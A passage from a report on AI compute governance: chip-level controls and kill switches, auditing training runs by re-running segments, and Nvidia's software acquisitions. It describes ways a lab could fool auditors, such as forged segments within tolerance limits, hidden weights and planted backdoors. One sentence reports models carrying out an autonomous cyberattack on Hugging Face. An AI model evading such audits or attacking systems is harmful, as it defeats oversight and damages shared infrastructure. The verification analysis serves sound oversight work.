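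One possible rule is a cap on the size of a training run. Each secure processor attaches a signed record of how much computing went into its accelerator's results. The next processor adds its own share and passes the record on. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations, and a lab tries to combine two sets of results that took 4 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the processor blocks the step. But if both sets came from the same earlier checkpoint, simple addition would count that earlier work twice. Petrie and colleagues list this among the problems engineers still have to solve. They also estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

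The secure processor would accept new rules only if k of n authorised parties had signed them. It might require an update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. Owners could always return to a permanently approved basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, so that the signatories could not impose ever harsher ones.

FlexHEG is the only one of the four proposals with a reported hardware prototype. The 2024 project aimed to build a proof of concept from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit that would not meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which is useful for monitoring. It doesn't test the hardest part, enclosing a hot data-centre GPU so that even a government couldn't get in unnoticed.

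A later overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), introduces a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The technical part covers adding the secure processor to existing machines as well as to new chips. Petrie and Aarne find the network card a promising place for it, because the card has access to the traffic between servers and buyers can already swap it for another company's, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems. A third party might therefore build a version for several makes of accelerator. That card wouldn't have access to data that GPUs exchange directly over NVLink, though, and an owner could remove it unless the enclosure prevented that.

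### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The United States had just allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, while members of Congress were proposing to make chipmakers track their products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese. Nvidia needed to reassure Chinese buyers about its current chips and dissuade American lawmakers from requiring changes to later ones.

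NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres. The company compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. NVIDIA accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

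Much of this argument is against secret controls, and the designs above aren't secret. The flexHEG proposal calls for open-source code that outsiders can inspect, and its processor sends nothing out without the owner's permission. Medical scanners don't need the chips that train frontier models, so a law could exempt them. But openness doesn't resolve Nvidia's point about control. An off-switch that the owner can overrule won't stop an owner who breaks the rules, so an effective one has to be one the owner can't overrule, which is the kind Nvidia objects to.

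Congress has so far put off deciding whether to require mechanisms that slow chips or shut them off. The original Chip Security Act bill would direct the Commerce Department to assess whether chips also need these mechanisms, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. CSIS reads the draft as avoiding mandatory kill switches and prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

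### The danger of a shared off-switch

Nvidia's signing key is already a single point of failure, since a thief could use it to make malicious firmware look genuine. The thief would still have to get that firmware onto each owner's machines. A licensing system is more fragile, because chips stop by default when licences stop arriving. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys, every chip that depends on them would be permanently useless. A bug in the security blocks could also shut out legitimate users.

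Most ways to reduce these risks also weaken the control. Backup keys protect against loss but create more copies that could be stolen. Longer licences let data centres keep running during a network failure but delay a deliberate stop. With three-month licences, a lab could start a 30-day training run, lose its authorisation the next day and still finish.

Dividing the keys among several parties has a similar trade-off. If k of n parties must sign a licence, a thief needs k keys, but n − k + 1 parties can block the licence by refusing. Raising the requirement from three of five to four of five means a thief needs four keys instead of three, but it also means two refusals, rather than three, are enough to stop everyone's chips. FlexHEG's permanent basic rules would make such a deadlock less disruptive by letting owners keep running smaller jobs.

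### Chips that never get the controls

New hardware would not change the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Gomes (2026), who favours controls of this kind, also counts older hardware among the problems of the transition in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

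Supporters can reply that governing new chips is enough over time, because old ones soon make up a small part of the total. A source that Petrie cites found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the controls, the share without them after t months would be

2^(−t/10)

or about 8% after three years. A lab that wanted to train the largest models would have to use governed chips.

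The reply is convincing for a rule aimed at frontier models, but less so for one that sets a fixed danger threshold. The number of old chips barely changes as their share shrinks, and better training methods let the same chips produce more capable models each year. Several thousand H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month or two, and could still do so in 2030, when they would be a tiny share of the world's computing power. Growth could also slow, which would keep old chips important for longer. Firmware licensing is the only proposal here that could put controls on the old chips themselves, and it would require Nvidia to sign the firmware and the owners to cooperate.

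### Would shared keys loosen Nvidia's hold?

Who could throttle, license or stop training on a chip depends on where the chip stores the keys. If they are in firmware, Nvidia can replace them, so a committee of regulators would hold its power only as long as Nvidia kept signing firmware that contained the committee's keys. Nvidia could not replace keys built into the silicon, but it would still decide whether to include them, and outsiders would have to take apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory had followed the design.

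A chip could also require a second signature on the firmware itself, so that Nvidia couldn't change it without the other parties' approval. They could then veto the removal of a control, but couldn't write a new one. Requiring a second signature would take new silicon, because the code that checks the first one sits in read-only memory. It could also delay urgent security fixes.

A separate secure processor would reduce Nvidia's control the most, since another company could make it and the parties could change its rules without asking Nvidia. They would still have to treat the accelerator's own reports with caution, because its firmware would remain closed.

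Shared keys are probably worth this trouble mainly between countries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that within one country, a regulator could rely on cloud companies to verify how customers use their chips. The United States can also give orders to Nvidia directly. China has no such authority over Nvidia and would have little reason to accept an off-switch that only Americans could use. So an agreement between the two countries would need keys that neither could use alone.

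## Can an auditor check a training run on another maker's hardware?

An agreement between the United States and China would also need a way to check that a declared training run happened as described. An auditor can do this by repeating parts of the run, even on a different make of chip from the lab's. On a different make, though, the auditor has to accept small differences in the results, unless the lab trains with special kernels that currently make training several times slower.

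### How re-running works

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed the basic scheme. Later versions mostly follow these steps:

1. The lab saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the running averages that its training algorithm keeps for each weight. It also records the order of the data, the random seeds and the settings.
2. It publishes a hash of each checkpoint, which commits it to the weights without revealing them.
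3. The auditor chooses some segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The lab hands over the two checkpoints and the data for each chosen segment.
5. The auditor trains from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

The lab has to publish the hashes before the auditor chooses segments, or it could prepare honest versions of only those segments. Each segment also has to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint has to be the model the lab released. Otherwise the lab could submit an honest training run of a different model.

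*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. This could verify practically every property of the run, including the model's design and its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a lab could hide finished weights in the supposed training data and submit code that copies them into the model instead of training it. The auditor therefore has to read the code as well as run it. Re-running also can't reveal a second run that the lab never declared.

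### Why two chips give different results

Computers store the numbers in training with a limited number of binary digits, and round after each addition. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can hold only even numbers. The order of addition then changes the answer:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

In the first line, 2,049 is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule rounds it to 2,048. The other 1 disappears the same way.

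In the earlier example of a training step, each entry of the matrix Y is a sum of 8,192 products, which a GPU divides among many threads. GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so fast software divides the work differently on each (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). Chips usually keep their running totals at higher precision than 16 bits, which reduces the differences between GPUs' results but doesn't eliminate them.

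Some of the differences come from the hardware itself. Nvidia's tensor cores, which multiply matrices, generally follow no numerical standard, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025). In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out by experiment how the cores add. In 16-bit multiplication, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, adds eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Two Nvidia chips can therefore give different answers when they run the same code.

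These gaps grow during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type could repeat its own results exactly, but the weights on different types drifted further apart as training continued. An auditor who used a different type of GPU from the lab's and required identical weights would therefore accuse an honest lab of cheating.

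### Checking training by allowing small differences

The simplest solution is a tolerance threshold. If W is the set of weights the lab claims and W′ is what the auditor gets, the auditor accepts the segment when

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

Choosing ε, the largest error an auditor will accept, is difficult. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that known forgeries were detectable when ε was no larger than the error of an honest re-run. With the original seeds, hardware and software, that error was zero. An auditor who can't test several kinds of hardware has to guess how large honest errors are, and guessing too high lets forgeries pass.

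Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients instead of weights. On the same data, the auditor computes one gradient, g′, at the weights from the re-run and another, g, at the weights the lab claimed. The segment passes if, at every percentile p that the auditor checks,

Q_p(|g′ − g|) ≤ B(p)

Q_p is the p-th percentile of the differences. B(p) is a limit based on honest runs on several chips, multiplied by three as a safety margin. A similar test covers relative differences. Checking many percentiles helps catch a change concentrated in a few weights, which a single distance can miss because it averages over all the weights.

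Su and colleagues set their limits using nine Nvidia GPUs and AMD's MI300X. When they reused limits from one training set-up for another, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. The test caught every instance of skipped work, outdated gradients, undeclared low precision and altered data. They also simulated an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change particular predictions. The attack never succeeded against their test, but it succeeded every time on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, against a weight-distance test with 2,000-step segments.

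In the main Qwen3-4B tests, though, Su and colleagues trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. They also left out attacks on the training algorithm's running averages, and they warn that the limits may fail after a large change in model, software or hardware. The method adds little computing because the lab can keep its usual kernels. Having a committee of five check 5% of a run added 14.3% to the total computing, and checking 1% added 3.1%.

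### Checking training by getting identical results

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical training results on different GPUs. The lab trains at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer's calculation, which removes most differences. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the lab records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

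Having the lab record rounding choices for the auditor to use gave identical weights across an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti, for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the lab and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For the larger model, GPT-2, the lab had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding records per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices. The method as tested wouldn't work on Trainium because it relies on 64-bit calculations, which Amazon's PyTorch software runs there at 32-bit precision.

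Gensyn, a company that wants to pool GPUs from owners who don't trust one another, fixes the order of addition instead. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's library of kernels, RepOps. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps can compute the entries of the result in any order, but always adds up the products within each entry in the same order. This makes it slower, because the chip can't divide each sum in whatever way is fastest. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters on an A100 took 67% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch and Nvidia's closed cuDNN library. On a T4, it took 374% longer.

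Disputes also take little computation to settle when results are exact. In Verde, two companies do the same training, and a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find where the checkpoints first differ. Both companies repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until the referee has isolated one training step, then one operation within it. The referee recomputes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies repeat less than 6% of the run.

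Verde's tests used single Nvidia GPUs and 32-bit numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended RepOps to a cluster and trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks. They also had to standardize the order in which servers combine gradients, how chips draw random numbers and how they handle numbers very close to zero. Apple's GPUs turn those tiny numbers into zero, so every other chip has to do the same.

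Anyone can now repeat a step of that run on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU and get the same result, bit for bit. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one H100 would need roughly 22 minutes. Donaghy and colleagues published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking a step in between has to start from the previous checkpoint and rerun each step up to that point, which could take more than a day on one H100.

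Standard PyTorch would have trained the model 5.2 times as fast on the same six servers. On one server, it was 6.8 times as fast. Hashing the model's state took another six seconds per step, although Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of that. The supported hardware doesn't include AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Gensyn describes RepOps as "proprietary", so an auditor who uses it depends on Gensyn's closed library instead of Nvidia's. Microsoft's earlier library, RepDL, uses the same fixed-order approach and is open source.

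Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, runs on a CPU and exactly reproduces the tensor-core multiplication of three generations of Nvidia GPU. It matched the real chips in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices. It requires no changes to the lab's chip and adds no overhead for the lab, but the auditor has to know which GPU the lab used. It doesn't yet cover attention or a complete model. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this kind of work to AMD's data-centre GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X.

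### Checking inference

Inference matters in a training audit because generating answers takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. One different word early in an answer can change everything after it, so an auditor who repeats the run could train on different text.

Even a single chip can give different answers to the same prompt. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the kernels add numbers, which can change the result. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. They gave identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The company later helped extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning, which should make it possible to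 re-run such training and get the same result.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, an auditor still needs the same chip. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an exact match requires the same model, software and device, but real services often mix several GPU types. The software needn't be secret, since *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, include batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes an alternative with less overhead, which generates text with ordinary fast kernels, checks it and redoes any part that doesn't match.

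AI-written kernels could make reproducibility worse. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, tested 83 published kernels from AI coding systems and found that 19 gave results that changed with the batch. When they added automatic checks to the writing process, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed gains. An auditor testing AI-ported code would also have to check whether its results change with the batch.

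Integers avoid the problem because adding them gives the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical language-model outputs on ARM and x86 processors, which come from different makers. OPEN-1B also uses 8-bit integers for most of its multiplications, which made it about 1.8 times as fast as the 16-bit floating-point version of RepOps.

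An auditor could also avoid regenerating the model's answers in reinforcement learning. The lab would save the answers, and the auditor would use them to re-run the weight updates. A separate, looser test could check whether the model was likely to have written them.

### Which chip and library the auditor needs

| Method | What it checks | Same chip as the lab? | Same closed library as the lab? |
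|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights (*Proof-of-Learning*) | Training | No, but a match allows a much stricter test | No |
| Limits on gradients (Su and colleagues) | Training | No, within the range of chips used to set the limits | No |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training | No, but all the tests used Nvidia GPUs | Not in principle; the tests used CUDA throughout |
| Fixed order of addition (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training and inference | No | Not Nvidia's, but Gensyn's RepOps |
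| Imitating the chip (Badash and colleagues) | Matrix multiplication in either | No, but the auditor must know which chip the lab used | No, but the auditor must know the order in which it adds |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Inference | Yes | No, but the same open kernels |
| Integer arithmetic | Inference | No | No |

Even where the table lists another chip as an option for the auditor, the lab's training code still has to run on that chip, and porting custom kernels can take months.

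### What re-running 1% costs and catches

The hypothetical run described earlier used 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost $21.6 million. Re-running 1% of it would take 72,000 GPU-hours and cost $216,000. An auditor with 100 H100s could do that in 30 days.

The lab also has to store checkpoints. If it keeps each weight in 16 bits and its two running averages in 32 bits each, as in OPEN-1B, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 2 terabytes per checkpoint. Storing a thousand checkpoints would cost about $40,000 a month at the cloud price used earlier for Gemma Scope 2, and storing ten thousand would cost about $400,000 a month.

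If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table assumes that the auditor re-runs 1% of the training and that the test recognises any false segment it opens.

| Share of segments altered | 1,000 segments, 10 checked | 10,000 segments, 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| A single segment | 1% | 1% |
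| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Shorter segments make the same 1% of computing far more effective against widespread cheating, but they require more storage. They don't help when the lab alters only one segment. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered segment, an auditor would have to re-run 95% of the training. OPEN-1B deals with this by letting many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run.

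Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. For one fine-tuning job, Su and colleagues calculate that the company doing the training should put down a deposit of about $2,436 if auditors check 1% of the work, but only $493 if they check 5%. The deposit deters a contractor who would cheat to save money, but a government that wanted a backdoor in a military model might be willing to lose it.

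Tolerance tests also produce false alarms. If an auditor checks 100 honest segments and each has a 0.055% chance of failing, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. At 1.1%, the worst rate Su and colleagues found, the chance is 67%. The auditor could repeat a failed segment on the lab's own type of chip, where a much stricter test is possible. Access to a few of the lab's chips is therefore useful even if the auditor runs most of the checks on another maker's.

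If the audit requires exact results, the lab bears the main cost. If reproducible kernels made the invented run five times slower, it would cost $108 million instead of $21.6 million, an increase hundreds of times larger than the cost the audit adds. That may be too pessimistic for a large model, because Arun and colleagues found that the slowdown shrinks as matrices grow, and Gensyn has had less time than Nvidia to tune its kernels. But a lab racing its competitors would be reluctant to accept even a 50% slowdown.

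### How much closed libraries get in the way

Even if Nvidia published the source code of cuBLAS and cuDNN, an auditor using AMD chips would still get slightly different numbers, because AMD's matrix units add differently. An exact check is possible despite rounding, as OPEN-1B proves, but on a different chip it would still require either a fixed order of addition or slow emulation of the lab's chip.

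Publishing the source code of Nvidia's library would help an auditor who wants to imitate the lab's chip. Hawkeye reproduces how a tensor core processes a small block of numbers, but a full multiplication combines many blocks in an order set by the library. Auditors could read that order in the source code instead of inferring it from tests, which only works sometimes and has to be repeated whenever Nvidia changes a kernel.

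Closed libraries also limit what a lab can offer an auditor. A lab can't change the order of addition inside cuBLAS, so it has to replace the kernel. A leading lab can do this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant and deterministic kernels, with little loss of speed, because cuBLAS couldn't provide batch invariance. A smaller lab might not have the engineers to do the same. DeepSeek's kernels make results repeatable on the hardware DeepSeek uses, which is easier than making them match results from another maker's hardware.

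The most practical audit would probably combine several methods. The auditor could first run a tolerance test on 1% of the run, using whatever chips it has. If a segment failed, both sides could narrow the dispute to a single operation, and the auditor could imitate the lab's chip for that operation alone. Imitation is slow, but that hardly matters for one operation. *TAO* (2025) narrows disputes this way without requiring identical results, by setting error limits for each operation and letting everyone keep their usual kernels. Closed code would be an obstacle mainly when imitating the chip, and only if the disputed operation came from one of Nvidia's libraries.

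Scale is a larger uncertainty, because OPEN-1B used 48 GPUs and Su and colleagues adjusted small parts of existing models. Neither project shows how errors in an honest training run behave across ten thousand chips. Permission is also a larger obstacle, because an auditor who re-runs training needs the weights, training code and data, which labs guard most closely.

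## What changes when the leading chipmaker buys tools that others depend on?

Since 2024, Nvidia has bought two companies whose software helps run AI training, Run:ai and SchedMD, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose software most outside researchers use to study models. Auditors are unlikely to lose any of these tools outright, because much of the code is open. More likely, a tool will work less well on other companies' chips, or nobody will maintain a feature that only researchers use.

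### What Nvidia bought

| Company | Date | Price | What its software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run:ai | Announced April 2024, completed December 2024 | $700 million | Divides a company's GPUs among its teams and jobs |
| SchedMD | Late 2025 | Undisclosed | Slurm assigns jobs to servers and records who ran what, where and for how long |
| Hugging Face | Agreed September 2026; Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 | $12.93 billion | Hosts models and datasets; its libraries load, run and modify them |

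Run:ai's platform runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software across many machines. ITdaily's *Nvidia gets EU approval for Run:AI acquisition ‘without conditions’* says the platform can divide the available GPUs among users. Nvidia open-sourced the platform's scheduler in 2025, but not the whole product.

Nvidia's price for Hugging Face includes about $11.9 billion for stockholders and up to about $1 billion to retain employees, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm backed Hugging Face's latest funding round, so some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors. They will give up whatever influence they had as part-owners of a platform that their own customers use.

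### How an owner can hurt rivals without closing anything

Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of one product to keep rivals out of the market for another, or to make it harder for them to compete there. A chipmaker that owns a popular tool can do this without banning rival chips, by supporting a rival's new chip six months late or choosing default settings that run fast only on its own hardware. It can also learn rivals' plans from usage data and bug reports.

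Competition authorities usually ask whether the owner could do these things, whether it would profit from them, and whether competition would suffer. For an owner that also sells chips, making the tool worse on rival chips is profitable if

xM > ym + K

Here x is the number of customers who respond by moving to the owner's chips, and M is the profit on each of them. The number who abandon the tool is y, and m is the profit the owner loses on each. K covers fines, legal costs and damage to the owner's reputation.

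Suppose the owner makes $500,000 from each chip customer and $5,000 from each tool customer. If 200 customers abandon the tool and only three buy the owner's chips, the owner loses $1 million and gains $1.5 million, so it comes out ahead if K is below $500,000. A company that earns nearly all its profit from chips can therefore have a reason to damage a tool it has just bought.

Often the owner has no such motive. If customers can easily change tools, hardly anyone will change chips instead, so x is close to zero. Damaging the tool can also cost the owner chip sales. A supercomputing centre with both Nvidia and AMD machines wants one scheduler for all of them, and if Slurm handled the AMD machines badly, the centre might replace it on the Nvidia ones too. Nvidia sells more chips when the software around them is good and cheap, so it has a reason to keep these tools popular.

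This test leaves out most overseers, because an auditor is usually neither a competitor nor a large customer. If Nvidia stopped maintaining a little-used logging feature for every make of chip, it would hurt an auditor who relied on the feature without harming competition.

### Why the European Commission cleared Run:ai

The Run:ai deal was too small to trigger an automatic EU review, but Italy asked the European Commission to examine it. According to Data Center Dynamics, the Commission found that Nvidia held a "dominant position" in data-centre GPUs, so it looked at whether Nvidia might make those GPUs work badly with the products of Run:ai's competitors. It cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December 2024.

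The Commission concluded that Nvidia would have "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to hinder compatibility with rival products. According to the text reprinted by EU Reporter, widely used tools already ensured that Nvidia's GPUs worked with those products, as Run:ai's competitors confirmed. Run:ai also had no significant position in its market, and customers could choose other suppliers or write their own software.

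A coalition of civil society groups had asked for an in-depth investigation. Its submission, ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), argues that Nvidia would use the software to make it even harder to compete with its chip business. The Commission had better evidence about Run:ai itself, since the companies with the most to lose said they could manage. But Nvidia maintains some of the software that connects its GPUs to Kubernetes, and all such software needs Nvidia's closed driver. Compatibility therefore depends partly on Nvidia's continued cooperation.

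Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai mattered little for overseers. Run:ai managed only Nvidia's GPUs at the time, so it had no support for other chips that Nvidia could neglect. Its usage reports could show an auditor which team had which GPUs, but labs that use other products have similar records. Anyone can copy the code of the open scheduling component and develop it separately, though they would have to rebuild the rest of the platform.

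Three weeks after the clearance, Nvidia sued the Commission, asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept Italy's request (*Nvidia v Commission*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). A win for Nvidia could make it harder for the Commission to examine other purchases of small companies with important software, such as SchedMD.

### What could happen to Slurm's records

The Commission's reasoning about Run:ai leaves most questions about Slurm open. Slurm has a far stronger position than Run:ai, particularly on supercomputers, and it manages rivals' accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia clearly could make Slurm work worse on its rivals' chips.

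Support for other makers' new accelerators would probably degrade first. Slurm detects accelerators through separate plug-ins for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon chips, and each plug-in has to be maintained as the chipmaker's software changes. If the AMD plug-in fell behind, administrators could still list their GPUs by hand, and Slurm would still record each job's owner, servers, start and end. An auditor could still estimate training compute from the number of chips and the running time in those records. The auditor might lose finer detail, such as how heavily each job used its GPUs, and would then have to get it from the chips' telemetry.

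Slurm's open-source licence lets anyone fork it, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. A fork also needs people who understand the code, and many of them now work for Nvidia. *Nvidia Boosts Executive Ranks with $900 M Acqui-Hire and First CMO Appointment* lists Danny Auble, one of SchedMD's leaders, among the executives who joined through the deal. AMD or a group of national laboratories could afford to hire or train replacements, but an audit organisation with five employees could not.

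Even a well-run fork helps an auditor only if the lab or cloud operator installs it. The job records stay in a database on the operator's machines. Owning SchedMD doesn't give Nvidia access to them, although customers who pay for support may send it logs and configuration files when something breaks. A supercomputing centre that runs on AMD chips might now hesitate to send those files.

When Nvidia bought SchedMD, it said it would keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. It has a good commercial reason to do so, since many of its customers also run other chips. The largest labs and cloud companies could move to in-house schedulers, as Google did long ago. The risk to overseers is probably greatest at universities and smaller cloud companies, which have fewer engineers to work around a neglected plug-in.

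### What people can and can't copy from Hugging Face

Hugging Face matters more to interpretability researchers than Run:ai and Slurm do. Tools such as TransformerLens download models from it, and NVIDIA says more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. StorageReview describes it as a common layer across fragmented AI software, one that companies use to assess and run models.

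Some of the likely harm to researchers would come from neglect rather than from foreclosure of rival chips. The basic attention setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library lets researchers save attention weights, but it slows the model down, and hardly any commercial users want it. An owner focused on speed might test that setting less often and let it break on new models. Researchers would then be as stuck as if they had been shut out deliberately, even on Nvidia's own GPUs.

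Researchers on other chips face slower support as well. Hugging Face has built add-on libraries for Trainium and TPUs, which would be easy to neglect. These libraries matter less than they did a year ago, now that Google and Amazon supply their own connections to PyTorch. Either company could also take over the add-ons because their code is open.

Nobody can fork the website in the same way, because a competitor could copy the public files but not the accounts, the private projects or users' habit of looking there first. An auditor can still protect a particular study cheaply by saving the models it uses. The 154 checkpoints of EleutherAI's 12-billion-parameter Pythia model take up about 24 gigabytes each, or 3.7 terabytes in total, and would cost roughly $74 a month to store at the cloud price used earlier. But saved copies don't help anyone find models that people upload later.

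Nvidia could also gain data. Download counts are already public, but the platform's owner might see much more, such as which companies are testing models on AMD's chips. Nvidia also publishes models, and auditors who find a dangerous flaw in one may not want to keep their unpublished results in a private project on a website Nvidia owns.

### What the US Justice Department is asking

Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Department of Justice is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Officials are reportedly also asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals (summarised in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions.

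The questions are part of a wider investigation, begun under President Biden, that covers Nvidia's investments, its sales practices and whether it pressured customers. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the department is also scrutinising the Run:ai and SchedMD purchases. US officials may therefore be considering the two tools together, while the Commission examined only Run:ai. France is also conducting an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

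The department has opened an inquiry but hasn't concluded that Nvidia broke the law or that the Hugging Face deal would harm competition, and it declined to comment to Reuters. It could drop the matter, negotiate conditions or go to court to block the purchase. As of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

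### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has made four main promises about Hugging Face: the platform will stay open to the whole industry, people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, other chipmakers will keep their support, and nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found the first three in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator and traced the fourth to a post by Jensen Huang, who also included it in the announcement on Nvidia's website.

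Huang resigned as chief executive on 11 November and returned on 1 December, which tested how far the promises depended on him. The filing stayed in place throughout, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the changes hadn't derailed the plan. But a filing is meant to inform investors, and Hugging Face's users have no obvious way to enforce it. A condition in a settlement with the Justice Department would be much stronger, because a court could punish Nvidia for breaking it.

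The promises also allow subtler kinds of foreclosure. Nvidia could support AMD's chips, as promised, but months later than it supports its own. None of the four promises covers default settings or what Nvidia may do with usage data. Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the deal closes, whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. That check would be useful, but to catch slow support, someone would also have to record how long it takes for each new chip to be supported.

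### Would a richer owner be better for auditors?

Hugging Face could benefit a lot from Nvidia's money. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thinks Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". The purchase price is less than three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its early 2026 rate, so Nvidia can afford to run the platform at a loss. Nvidia also has a reason to do so, because people who download open models need chips to run them.

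Auditors would probably benefit most from better security. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face. An intruder who altered a popular library or a model's files could corrupt the results of everyone who used them. Nvidia says it will help improve the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation. An independent Hugging Face might have struggled to pay for defences against attackers like these.

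Nvidia is less certain to fund interpretability tools, because they sell few chips. A fork might not fill that gap. AMD would have a strong reason to pay for one if Nvidia neglected AMD support, and auditors could use it for free, but researchers would have to maintain the basic attention setting themselves if Nvidia neglected it. Gradual neglect also makes a fork harder to organise, because people have no obvious moment to leave when a plug-in falls slightly further behind with each release. By contrast, many OpenOffice developers left to start LibreOffice in 2010, within a year of Oracle buying the company behind OpenOffice.

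An interpretability researcher who uses Nvidia's GPUs and open models will therefore probably gain from the Hugging Face deal, while one who uses other chips has more to lose. The purchases matter less for an auditor who wants to inspect a closed model, because they don't change who holds its weights. Nvidia could reduce the risk to all of them by giving control of Slurm and the Transformers library to an independent foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch in 2022. Nvidia could still pay most of the engineers, but rival chipmakers and researchers would have a formal say in what the official versions support.

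## Would open, portable software widen oversight or fragment it?

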